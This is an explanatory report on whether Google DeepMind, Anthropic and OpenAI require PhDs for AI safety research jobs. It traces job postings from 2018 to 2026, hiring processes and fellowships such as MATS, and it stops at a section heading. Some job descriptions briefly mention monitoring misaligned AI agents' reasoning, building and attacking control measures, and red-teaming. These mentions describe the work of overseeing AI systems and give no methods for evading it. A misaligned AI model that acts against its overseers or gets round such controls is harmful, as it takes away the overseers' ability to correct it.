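# PhD requirements for research roles at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

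## Research job titles and where the PhD expectation came from

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI develop some of the world's most capable AI systems. All three employ people to do AI safety research, which aims to keep such systems from causing serious harm or acting against the wishes of the people who build and use them. Google DeepMind commonly expects a PhD for the job title Research Scientist, though it has usually added "or equivalent practical experience" after the degree. Applicants for its Research Engineer jobs, and for many research jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, often do not need a PhD.

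A stricter version of the PhD rule circulated for years and still shapes how people plan their careers. It grew out of advice and job postings from before 2025 that are now out of date.

### The degree

A PhD is a doctorate earned through several years of supervised original research, ending in a thesis. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, students spend most of that time on research projects, which they write up for conferences such as ICML and ICLR. They learn techniques such as comparing a new method against a baseline, or repeating a run with different random seeds to see whether the result holds. They also practice choosing a question worth a year of work, which is harder to teach.

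In the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then a Research Scientist on DeepMind's safety team, said a PhD can take five or six years in the United States. In Europe it tends to take three or four, but applicants need a master's degree first. Competition for places was already fierce, and Leike advised students to publish at least one paper before applying. Students in the United States can leave with a master's after about two years, and Leike mentioned students who had gone to a top industry lab roughly halfway through their PhD.

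### Titles, and who leads the research

Google DeepMind uses the title Research Scientist for people it expects to propose and lead research. Research Engineers mainly build and run experiments: they write the code that trains a model, work out why a training run failed and measure what came out of it. In 2018 Leike described the engineers' work at DeepMind as implementation, done together with researchers, who then had more time for conceptual questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have often put both kinds of people under a single title, Member of Technical Staff, which gives an outsider little idea of who does what. (Anthropic has advertised for scientists and engineers by name all the same.)

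Even at Google DeepMind, the title does not settle who decides what to study. Rohin Shah leads the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on severe risks from advanced AI. Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of career advice for people in alignment, the part of safety research concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, draws a more useful distinction between research leads and research helpers. A research lead generates research ideas, filters out the weak ones and decides how to respond to results. Research helpers mainly carry out research that a lead has proposed. 80,000 Hours calls them research contributors in *AI safety technical research*, a career review that Shah read and commented on.

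Shah associated the PhD with the lead role. Most leads had a doctorate in AI or something close to it, because research skills are hard to learn outside a PhD programme. Shah knew of several leads without the degree, though, and thought mentorship programmes or independent research could sometimes replace it. Moving up from helper to lead was possible but uncommon. 80,000 Hours made a similar distinction in its advice. A strong software engineer could apply for contributor jobs straight away, even without a background in machine learning, while someone who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD would be on track to become a lead.

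This claim is about where people learn to lead research. A lab with no degree requirement could still end up with mostly PhDs among its leads, because few other applicants had learned the skill. Much of the confusion about DeepMind comes from mistaking this claim for one about whom a company will consider.

### What DeepMind's own people said, 2018 to 2022

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that a PhD was "usually the requirement" for a researcher's job, but that there were ways around it. People could join the Google Brain Residency, a training programme at what was then Google's other AI lab, or start a PhD and leave midway for industry. Research engineers did not strictly need the degree, but they had to be very good at coding, understand machine learning and keep up with the research. Leike said his own team wanted to hire people with a machine learning PhD "or equivalent experience".

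Leike also said that the degree was a proxy. The team cared about a set of related skills, and a PhD was the established way to get them. Online courses could teach the tools of machine learning but, in his view, not how to do research, and people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to be very successful. The advice also reflected a hiring problem, because DeepMind wanted more safety researchers but could not find enough people who had the machine learning background and also cared about safety. The case for a PhD in 2018 therefore depended heavily on how few other places there were to train, and on the judgement of one researcher on a small team.

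Four years later, in May 2022, DeepMind advertised jobs on two safety teams and described what the teams expected for each role. The Alignment Team ran many small projects on different approaches, while the Scalable Alignment Team tried to make promising approaches work on the largest models. Both teams wanted Research Scientists and Research Engineers, and the Scalable Alignment Team also wanted software engineers. They expected Research Scientists to have more research experience and a longer record of papers, software engineers to be better at designing and writing large programs with other people, and Research Engineers to fall somewhere in between.

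The teams called the boundaries between these jobs blurry. Research Engineers could propose and lead projects "if capable", and some did. The post linked to a recent paper whose last author, usually the senior person on a machine learning project, was a Research Engineer.

The teams did not expect Research Engineers or software engineers to have a PhD. A Research Scientist could also do without one by demonstrating comparable research skill, "though we do not expect to see such candidates in practice". As a rough guide for engineers, the teams said they would probably want to interview anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and whose interests matched the team's. They gave no similar guide for scientists. The Scalable Alignment Team was also hiring cognitive scientists to run experiments on human judgement, and these candidates needed a track record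 in cognitive science but no machine learning experience.

The aside about not expecting such candidates matters as much as the permission before it. It was a prediction about who would apply, made by people who had presumably read many applications. Applicants without a doctorate were still formally allowed to apply, but they could reasonably have read the aside as a polite refusal. The teams seem to have worried about discouraging people, since they introduced the list by saying that applicants often overestimated what they were looking for.

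### Did DeepMind explicitly require a PhD?

Career guides of the period told readers that research roles at DeepMind would probably require a PhD, and people in the field often dropped the "probably". DeepMind's own posting for *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment* was less strict. The only item under the skills and experience it looked for was "PhD in a technical field, or equivalent practical experience". This equivalence clause let applicants offer practical experience instead of the degree, and the PhD itself could be in any technical field. The posting listed a PhD in machine learning, computer science, statistics, computational neuroscience, mathematics or physics among the things that would be "an advantage".

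DeepMind did not explicitly require a PhD for this job, let alone one in machine learning. This evidence covers only one safety team, and other parts of the company may well have been stricter, in their written requirements or in their hiring practice.

DeepMind is partly responsible for turning a soft requirement into a hard one. Higher up in the same posting, it described its Research Scientists as people who had pioneered research "in PhDs, post-docs or professorships". Readers without a doctorate would not have recognised themselves in that description, and might have stopped before reaching the clause that accepted "equivalent practical experience". DeepMind also did not explain what it would accept as equivalent. Applicants would find that harder to judge than whether they had a degree, and cautious people tend to assume they don't qualify.

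Retelling contributed more to the expectation of a PhD. The Leike interview is a small example, with the careful and shortened versions on the same page. In the conversation, Leike mentioned equivalent experience more than once and named particular alternatives. In their introduction, Wiblin and Harris left out the alternatives and described the steps for joining him at DeepMind as studying computer science and mathematics, publishing a paper before applying for a PhD, finding a supervisor with plenty of time, going to the top conferences and getting hired. They didn't misreport anything, since a summary has to leave something out and an exception that few people use is the obvious candidate.

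Meeting DeepMind's staff would not have corrected the mistaken belief that a PhD was compulsory. If nearly all the Research Scientists an outsider meets have PhDs, that could be because DeepMind requires the degree or because few qualified people apply without one. The belief can also reinforce itself, because people without a PhD who hear that it is compulsory do not apply, and the hiring team then has even less reason to expect them. It is hard to judge how much this happened without figures on who applied and who was rejected.

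The PhD expectation also spread to jobs it had never covered. Huyen, in *Do I need a Ph.D. to work in machine learning?*, observed that people who think all of machine learning demands a doctorate often cite postings for research scientist jobs, which make up a very small part of the field. The expectation spread to DeepMind's Research Engineers, for example, even though the 2022 hiring post explicitly stated that they did not need a PhD.

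Before 2025, a person without a PhD could in principle apply to be a Research Scientist on DeepMind's safety teams and be considered under the equivalence clause, but the hiring team expected nobody to use it. The realistic way in was as a Research Engineer, with some prospect of leading projects later.

### Anthropic and OpenAI before 2025

Anthropic played down the division between scientists and engineers. "We do not have boundaries between engineering and research", the company wrote in its *Resident* job posting, which was online in April 2024, and it expected all its technical staff to contribute to both. The residency lasted six to twelve months and was for people moving into machine learning from other fields. Anthropic did not list a degree among its requirements, which were Python, linear algebra and calculus, enough deep learning to implement the basic ideas, and significant experience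 in research or software engineering.

The same sentence about boundaries appeared in Anthropic's general posting for Research Scientists, which was online by May 2024. The only item Anthropic marked as required was a major role in at least one research project related to machine learning. Quantitative science in another field counted as a plus. In a Research Engineer posting from December 2024, Anthropic listed "formal certifications or education credentials" and previous experience with machine learning research among the things candidates need not have.

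Anthropic's jobs were still hard to get. The engineer's posting also called for five or more years of industry experience, about as long as an American PhD takes. The scientist's job had an advertised salary of $280,000 to $600,000, and Anthropic warned that it received many applications and might not reply. Thousands of people could meet the minimum of one machine learning project, so it is a poor guide to who got an offer. But applicants without a PhD could simply describe their project to Anthropic, while those applying to be Research Scientists at DeepMind had to persuade a reader that their experience was worth a doctorate.

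OpenAI's practice was closer to Anthropic's. Huyen found only two requirements in its research scientist posting: a track record of new ideas in machine learning and experience writing high-performance deep learning code, which OpenAI marked as optional. A record of new ideas is hard to build, and many people build theirs during a PhD, but the posting did not require the degree.

In *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes that valuing research and engineering equally was one of the company's founding principles. By his account, a quarter of the team mainly used software skills, a quarter mainly used machine learning skills, and half used a mix of both. A company staffed this way has less reason to separate scientists with doctorates from engineers without them. Later, at an OpenAI Forum event, staff described the OpenAI Residency as a way into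 research roles for people with no background in deep learning or research.

By 2024, people discussing the labs online, including some insiders, considered it normal for OpenAI and Anthropic to hire researchers without PhDs. Many of these researchers had an undergraduate degree and some had a master's, usually along with experience in research, machine learning or engineering. One person had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after teaching themselves machine learning and publishing papers with little mentorship, but cautioned others against generalizing from such an unusual case. Participants in the same discussion still saw DeepMind as the exception among industry labs, although one thought it had begun to loosen its PhD requirement for Research Scientists slightly.

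## What the job postings ask for in 2025 and 2026

Since the start of 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have rarely required a PhD for safety research jobs. Google DeepMind still lists the degree in some postings, though not in the recent ones for its main safety team. Anthropic's minimum for full-time jobs is a bachelor's degree or equivalent, and OpenAI leaves degrees out of most of its safety postings. Several of the jobs, however, call for experience that is harder to get than a doctorate.

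The Google DeepMind wording comes from job boards, which copy postings and often keep them after a company takes them down. Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI wording comes from the companies' own sites.

### Google DeepMind

The two safety teams that advertised in 2022 later became the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. When that team advertised in February 2025, it dropped the earlier discouraging aside and told Research Scientist applicants that it was "fine if you don't have a PhD" as long as they could show comparable research skill. As before, it did not expect engineers to have a PhD. The team planned to hire mainly engineers at first and a more even mix later in the year, and it said a lack of people was by far its biggest constraint.

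Some other Google DeepMind postings required a PhD. *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness*, online in July 2025, required a PhD in computer science or a related field, with no alternative, and a strong publication record at top machine learning conferences. *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, which closed to applicants that December, also listed no alternative to a PhD, but it accepted a wider range of subjects, including philosophy, sociology and law. The job was to study how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might affect politics, law, the economy and relationships.

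Neither job appears to have been on Rohin Shah's team, so someone who searched the company's vacancies for "alignment" or "AGI" could easily have misunderstood what that team wanted.

Google DeepMind's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI* (2026), a July posting for a job in Toronto, listed as minimum qualifications a PhD "or equivalent practical experience", two years of leading a research agenda, and experience with several kinds of model. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, copied the posting to its job board and labelled the required degree "PhD", a label that omits the option of equivalent experience.

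A month earlier, Google DeepMind's posting for *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* (2026) did not mention a PhD, even among the preferred qualifications. The minimum was a bachelor's degree in a technical field or equivalent practical experience. The work was to identify how misaligned AI agents might cause harm, build controls that monitor their reasoning and behaviour, and test those controls by attacking them.

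The hardest requirement, further down the list, was experience in "a frontier AI research and development environment" and in the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones. Few employers can provide either kind of experience. An engineer with a bachelor's degree and two years at a rival lab could meet every minimum requirement, while someone who had just finished a machine learning PhD might not. The advertised salary was $174,000 to $253,000, compared with $141,000 to $202,000 for the previous year's multimodal alignment job, which required a PhD.

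Shah's team went further in merging the two kinds of job. It wanted applicants for Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026), posted in July, to have a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. Despite the title, the team said it had openings for both Research Scientists and Software Engineers, depending on the applicant's background. The duties included research on new alignment methods.

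That same month the team told applicants that it saw the role as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science. It did not mention PhDs. Some of its jobs relied more on engineering and did not require an experienced researcher, but researchers had to be fairly skilled engineers. This differs quite a bit from the division of labour Leike described in 2018.

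The apparent relaxation from compulsory PhDs in 2025 to bachelor's degrees in 2026 may partly reflect a change in the format of DeepMind's postings. All three 2026 postings follow Google's format, with a list of minimum qualifications, and all three include the clause "or equivalent practical experience". The two 2025 postings that require a PhD follow DeepMind's older format. DeepMind had used the clause in that format too, so the format alone doesn't explain the requirement, but the switch to Google's format may have added the clause to postings from teams that would otherwise have left it out.

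### Anthropic

Anthropic's general minimum for full-time jobs is a bachelor's degree or "an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience", according to an April posting for its Fellows Program (Anthropic, 2026). The field must be relevant to the job, which applicants can show through coursework, training or work.

On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers. It says they will do better in the interviews and have as much say in the company's direction as anyone else. Engineers are often first authors on its papers. For someone without a PhD, this is fairly direct advice not to hold out for a scientist's title.

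One posting seems to contradict this. Anthropic lists an advanced degree, "MS or PhD", as the first qualification in its undated posting for *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, a job developing large language models. Near the bottom, Anthropic says it requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and it encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification. The most likely explanation is that the hiring team wrote the list and the company added its standard minimum. Even the stricter requirement accepts a master's degree. But someone with only a bachelor's degree might read the first qualification and not apply, even if the team would have considered them.

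Anthropic's Fellows Program is exempt from the general minimum. It offers funding and mentorship for four months of research "regardless of previous experience". Between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer.

A low formal minimum does not guarantee many openings for beginners. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. A PhD is one way to develop autonomy and judgement, which a recent graduate may have had little chance to show.

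### OpenAI

In *Researcher, Alignment*, a posting online in November 2026, OpenAI looked for a "PhD or equivalent experience in research" in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field. It used the same wording in *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, an alignment posting online in March 2025, so there is no sign that the requirement loosened between the two. The equivalence clause is narrower than Google DeepMind's because the experience has to be in research, but OpenAI put it under the heading "You might thrive in this role if you", which is softer than a list of minimum qualifications.

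Four other safety postings from 2026 had no degree line:

- OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* was for work on training models to follow what users intend and to report their own mistakes. OpenAI suggested competitive programming and mathematics contests as evidence of technical skill, along with engineering and research projects.
- OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, which OpenAI posted in May, was for work on supervising AI agents and correcting them.
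- OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* concerned chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and whether monitors can use it to catch misbehaviour.
- OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* was open to people with no previous experience in safety. Its salary range started at $380,000, well above the other safety jobs.

The first three called for strong hands-on experience training, evaluating or debugging large models, which can be hard to get without access to a lab's computers. For OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* role, a PhD, master's degree or equivalent experience was "nice to have but not required". OpenAI did want at least four years of experience in AI red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), security research or a related field, which is a lot for such a young area of work.

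OpenAI's general *Research Scientist* posting, which it uses to consider people for every team, did not mention a degree in November 2026 either. Applicants needed a record of new or improved ideas in machine learning, which they could show with first-author publications or projects.

In early 2026 OpenAI also advertised a research job for people who were doing a PhD or had recently finished one. An investor's job board dated the posting, *Research Scientist, PhD* (2026), to 26 February. The salary was $250,000 to $380,000, and OpenAI had stopped taking applications by July.

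Three weeks after that posting, OpenAI advertised an Early Career Cohort, mainly for undergraduates and recent graduates. The cohort's posting, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, listed exceptional mathematical or algorithmic problem-solving among the minimum qualifications, but no degree. OpenAI strongly encouraged applications from people who had done well in contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad or the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Recruits would join as full-time staff, spend a month in a research bootcamp and then match with a permanent team. They would earn $295,000, $45,000 more than the bottom of the range for the PhD job.

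OpenAI said that many of its strongest researchers had first stood out in such contests. It gave no figures, and the remark does not show how often contest winners become good researchers. A top result in the Putnam is probably rarer than a doctorate, so few undergraduates can qualify this way.

The OpenAI Residency takes a wider range of people. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) offered $18,300 a month for six months on a research team, with a mentor, to people with strong technical ability "regardless of formal credentials". OpenAI mentioned self-taught engineers as well as researchers from mathematics, physics and neuroscience, and said it might consider some residents for full-time jobs afterwards. Jackie Hehir, who manages the programme, said residents were neither seeking PhDs in machine learning nor coming from other AI labs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building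 AI talent from the ground up* (2025). OpenAI scheduled the first residency cohort for April 2022. Its *Emerging Talent* page also offers full-time research jobs to people with up to three years' experience, including the self-taught.

### The degree lines compared

In the table, a dash means that the company named no degree.

| Company | Role | Date | Degree named | Equivalence clause | Where the wording comes from |
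|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness | Online July 2025 | PhD | No | Job board |
| Google DeepMind | Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research | Closed December 2025 | PhD | No | Job board |
| Google DeepMind | Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control | June 2026 | Bachelor's | Yes | Job board |
| Google DeepMind | Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment | July 2026 | Bachelor's | Yes | Job board |
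| Google DeepMind | Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI | July 2026 | PhD | Yes | Job board |
| Anthropic | General minimum for full-time jobs | April 2026 | Bachelor's | Yes | Job board |
| Anthropic | Research Engineer, Pre-training | Undated | Master's or PhD in the list; bachelor's as the stated minimum | For the bachelor's only | Company site |
| OpenAI | Residency 2026 | December 2025 | None | – | Job board |
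| OpenAI | Research Scientist, PhD | February 2026 | PhD, recent or in progress | No | Job board |
| OpenAI | Early Career Cohort | March 2026 | None | – | Job board |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Alignment Oversight | May 2026 | None | – | Company site |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Alignment Science | Online June 2026 | None | – | Company site |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Misalignment Research | Online June 2026 | PhD or master's, optional | Yes | Company site |
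| OpenAI | Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability | Online August 2026 | None | – | Company site |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations | Online September 2026 | None | – | Company site |
| OpenAI | Researcher, Alignment | Online November 2026 | PhD | Yes | Company site |
| OpenAI | Research Scientist | Online November 2026 | None | – | Company site |

### What has changed, and what postings cannot show

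The clearest change is on Google DeepMind's safety team, which by July 2026 was treating Research Engineer and Research Scientist as one role and choosing between the two titles based on the person's background. Other teams at the company may still treat them as separate roles.

OpenAI now has separate hiring routes for people finishing PhDs and for undergraduates who excel in competitions, alongside its older Residency and ordinary postings. A PhD student and an undergraduate could both have started there as Research Scientists in 2026. Anthropic dropped most of the distinction between scientists and engineers before 2025 and has hardly changed its position since.

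These postings are too few to measure a trend. Teams write their own requirements, and a different selection from the same months might look stricter or looser. *Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, updated on 25 November 2026. If the archive keeps the full text of each posting, someone could count the degree requirements at those two companies, but there would be no equivalent figure for Google DeepMind, where the PhD question matters most.

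In Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted vacancies by type of work but did not report degree requirements. They found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026. They also cautioned that a single Research Engineer listing might lead to one hire, ten or none, so even a complete count of degree requirements in postings would not show how many people each company hired without a PhD.

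## How applicants are selected and what can stand in for a PhD

In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team describes step by step how it chooses among applicants (Farquhar and Shah, 2026).

### How DeepMind's safety team chooses

Applicants send a CV, and the team strongly advises adding a short note with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want the job. A person reads the note, and Farquhar and Shah asked for plain reasons instead of "corporate waffle". Those who pass this screen have a short interview, which the team designed so that heavy practice would not help. It includes no "leetcode", the stock programming puzzles that applicants to software companies rehearse.

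Fairly few applicants go on to a "remote onsite" of about four interviews on a range of topics. Very few then have interviews to match them with a particular team. The whole process usually takes at least a couple of months.

A PhD could matter most at the CV screen, when the team knows least about the applicant. The team might take it as a sign that the applicant can do research, especially for jobs that need an experienced researcher. It could matter again at team matching, if a manager wants someone who can lead a project straight away. In the interviews between those steps, the team can test applicants directly, and a PhD helps mainly through what they learned while earning it.

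One of the team's main criteria is that applicants believe AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and most PhDs don't help show this. Farquhar and Shah said this belief was especially hard to judge from a CV. Applicants whose past jobs don't show it need to explain why they want to move into the field. A machine learning PhD who worked on image compression would need to explain this as much as a self-taught engineer would.

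The team had the same problem in 2022. Shah said then that many applicants sent no cover letter, or one that didn't mention alignment, and the team couldn't tell whether they were uninterested in alignment or just hadn't bothered to explain their interest. The team started asking applicants directly.

### From theory questions to coding agents

In 2022, applicants to DeepMind's safety teams went through the company's standard process. For Research Engineers, this included technical interviews on mathematics and statistics, machine learning, and computer science. Shah said the mathematics and machine learning questions were mostly factual or theoretical, though applicants might have to derive some results on the spot. Research Scientists had a coding interview too.

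The Alignment Team had no fixed pass mark. Shah could imagine hiring a scientist who did only adequately on machine learning and rather badly on coding, if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning.

Someone who had just finished a machine learning PhD would have had an advantage on the theory questions, because they had probably studied or taught the material recently. By July 2026 the team let applicants use coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code) without limit in every engineering interview. It mostly cared how productive people would be with strong agents, and it expected most of those who chose not to use them to fail.

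When an agent writes the code, an interviewer learns little from whether the applicant remembers syntax. The interviewer can still see how the applicant breaks up a problem, what they ask the agent to do, and whether they notice when the result is wrong. Researchers practise these skills during a PhD, but experienced engineers also use them every day. The change probably makes memorised theory and fast hand-coding less valuable, but it doesn't clearly favour applicants with or without a PhD.

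Anthropic describes a more conventional interview, with live coding in tools such as Colab and CodeSignal for technical jobs. Applicants can look things up, but Anthropic advises them to know basic syntax and standard libraries well enough not to lose time. The company gives no feedback on resumes or interviews, so rejected applicants cannot find out whether lacking a degree counted against them. They can apply again after 12 months, or sooner if their skills or experience have changed substantially.

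### Evidence that is hard to fake

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models to explain their behavior. In career advice from September 2025, he described hiring as a bet that managers make with little information, because every applicant wants to look like a perfect fit and a manager can't learn much about someone without working with them for a while. Managers therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake.

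Nanda thinks the best evidence an applicant can offer is good public research. If that record is strong enough, interviewers may only need to check for warning signs and confirm that the applicant can write code and run experiments.

Nanda's account explains how a PhD can help even when nobody requires it. A university normally grants one only after examiners have read several years of the candidate's work. Someone who finishes has probably stuck with a difficult problem through long stretches when nothing worked. But the supervisor may have chosen the problem, and the quality of supervision varies widely.

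A PhD is also weak evidence of engineering ability. At a large lab, a researcher may have to work in a codebase shared with hundreds of colleagues, which few students do. Nanda listed weak engineering among the most common reasons the interpretability team turned down researchers who otherwise seemed promising. The wider safety team will probably need more engineers, because Farquhar and Shah expect it to spend more of its effort putting research into practice. They expect Google DeepMind to depend on the team's controls for safety in the near future, and those controls have to be built and maintained.

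Public papers let a manager judge the work itself. Nanda thought it made no difference whether someone wrote a good paper in a prestigious PhD programme or on their own. A careful blog post could count too. It is hard to tell from a list of six authors who had the idea or who found the bug. A famous co-author does not guarantee quality either. Nanda suspected that at least one of the papers they had recently co-authored was substantially false.

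Conference acceptance adds less to an application than outsiders might expect. Nanda pointed to an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which suggested that a separate group of reviewers would have rejected half of the papers chosen as highlights. AI has also made papers easier to produce, and Nanda credited better language models with a good part of the recent improvement in mentees' work. As agents do more of the coding and writing, a finished paper becomes weaker evidence of what its author can do without them, although a team that hires people to work with agents may not mind.

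A mentor's reference can provide information about an applicant that a paper doesn't. Nanda considered productivity and conscientiousness incredibly important but very hard to judge in an interview, whereas someone who has supervised the applicant for months will have a good idea of both. But the hiring manager has to trust the mentor. Nanda thought people exaggerate so much in references, especially in the United States, that praise from a stranger is mostly useless. A few honest lines from someone the manager knows could therefore count for more than a glowing letter from a professor in another field. This favours applicants who already have contacts in AI safety.

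Results in supervised competitions, which OpenAI uses to recruit its Early Career Cohort, are harder to fake than any of these. A high score in the Putnam is strong evidence that someone can solve difficult mathematical problems quickly. But contestants know that each problem can be solved within hours. Researchers may spend months on a question without knowing whether it has an answer, and they often must also choose the question.

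Anthropic tells applicants who have done interesting independent research, written a thoughtful blog post or contributed to open-source software to put that at the top of their resume. Nanda gave similar advice about emails to researchers in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that a meaningful contribution to a software library or a paper was often more interesting than membership of a particular lab. Even applicants with a PhD might do better to start with their best project rather than the degree.

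### What Anthropic's staff figures show

Anthropic says that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no previous experience of machine learning, and plenty of its employees never went to college. A PhD is therefore not a condition of working there, but these figures don't show an applicant's chances of being hired, which also depend on how many people with and without PhDs applied.

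The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. In each case, 1,000 people apply and the company hires 20, of whom 10 have a PhD.

| Applicants with a PhD | Share of them hired | Share of other applicants hired | Chance for a PhD holder compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 10 of 200, or 5% | 10 of 800, or 1.25% | Four times as high |
| 500 (50%) | 10 of 500, or 2% | 10 of 500, or 2% | The same |
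| 600 (60%) | 10 of 600, or about 1.7% | 10 of 400, or 2.5% | Two-thirds as high |

The same staff figure could therefore mean that PhD holders have a large advantage, no advantage, or a disadvantage. When half of the people hired have PhDs, the last column is the share of applicants without a PhD divided by the share with one. Even if Anthropic published these shares, they would not isolate the effect of the degree, because applicants with PhDs probably also have more papers and research experience.

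The figure also combines engineers with researchers, so it doesn't show what share of researchers have PhDs. If Anthropic had equal numbers of each, 80% of researchers and 20% of engineers could have PhDs, or 50% of both groups. The doctorates can be in any field, so some PhD holders may also be among those who had never worked on machine learning. The figure covers current staff, including people who joined years ago, and the share may be different among recent hires.

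### Leads without PhDs, and professors

Nanda has only an undergraduate degree and was leading DeepMind's interpretability team by age 26. He told 80,000 Hours that this happened more or less by accident. He had joined to do individual research, the team's lead stepped down a few months later, and he gradually took over.

Nanda put most of this down to luck, especially starting on mechanistic interpretability when very few people worked on it. In a small, fast-growing field, a newcomer can quickly become one of the most experienced people. Hundreds of people now work on interpretability, so that would be harder for someone starting today. They might have a better chance in a newer area of safety research. Nanda had also worked at Anthropic and has published many papers, which is the kind of evidence Nanda tells others to produce.

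The labs are also recruiting academics with far more experience than a PhD. Ben Levinstein, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Illinois, took leave to work at Anthropic and planned to leave the university for the company in the autumn, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post article, reports that the prize-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was joining OpenAI's safety division and that Google and Anthropic had hired economics professors.

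*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a 2026 study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, finds that younger AI researchers account for most of the growth in moves from academia to industry, although professors are the most visible recruits. Researchers who moved permanently went on to earn 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia, and they wrote 65% fewer papers a year.

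A professor has years of published work as well as a PhD, and a company can read that work before making an offer, so these hires do not show that the companies have gone back to requiring doctorates. Nanda and Levinstein have very different qualifications, but both had done a good deal of research that employers could judge.

### Fellowships as a substitute

People without a public record or a trusted reference can get both through a research fellowship. The best-known in AI safety is MATS, which pairs fellows with researchers from places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Fellows in its winter 2027 cohort do research for 12 weeks and receive a $6,400 monthly stipend, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. MATS welcomes technical applicants with no machine learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. Nanda, who mentors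 fellows there, has said people completely new to interpretability can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers, or roughly one for every 18 applicants. MATS first used a language model to screen out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then used language models to score the remaining applications. About 600 people advanced to the last stage, where mentors ranked the applicants to their own projects.

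For experimental research, MATS calculated the score as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The formula has no separate term for a degree, though a PhD could raise an applicant's score for research skills. MATS multiplied that score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen projects, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.60 if distant. For example, if a biologist with a PhD scored 90 for research skills and an engineer with a few months of safety research scored 60, the adjustment could lower the biologist's score to 54 and leave the engineer's at 60. Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, or 7% of the total, so an outstanding contest result would not have been enough by itself to get someone selected.

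PhD holders are a minority of MATS applicants. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants whose highest degree was a doctorate went from 20% to 28% over four cohorts. The figure for summer 2026 was 8%, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so MATS probably changed how it recorded degrees. Among the 72 former fellows who answered the survey in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 20% had a PhD, 40% a master's degree and 40% a bachelor's.

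MATS reports that 80% of fellows who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded a start-up in the area. In an earlier call for applications, it counted more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits, so the total does not show how many got jobs at the three companies. In an interview with Nanda, 80,000 Hours said that of the roughly 50 people he had mentored over four years, around seven were working at frontier AI companies.

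MATS picks people who already look promising, and some of them would have found such jobs without it. Only 123 alumni answered its 2025 survey, and those with good outcomes were probably more likely to respond. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These answers suggest that fellows gain some of the same things as PhD students, including training and someone to vouch for them, in months instead of years.

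The Anthropic Fellows Program addresses the hiring manager's lack of information more directly, because Anthropic can watch fellows do research for months before deciding whether to hire them. The offer rate of 25% to 50% covers only people admitted to the program, so an applicant's chance of getting a job this way is considerably lower.

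## How the hiring norms bear on the decision to do a PhD

People who want to do safety research at these companies have had two main reasons to get a PhD. An employer might require one, or they might need years of training before they could lead research. Looser requirements, such as OpenAI leaving the degree out of a posting, weaken the first reason. They weaken the second much less, because they don't make anyone better at choosing research questions.

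### The PhD as a credential

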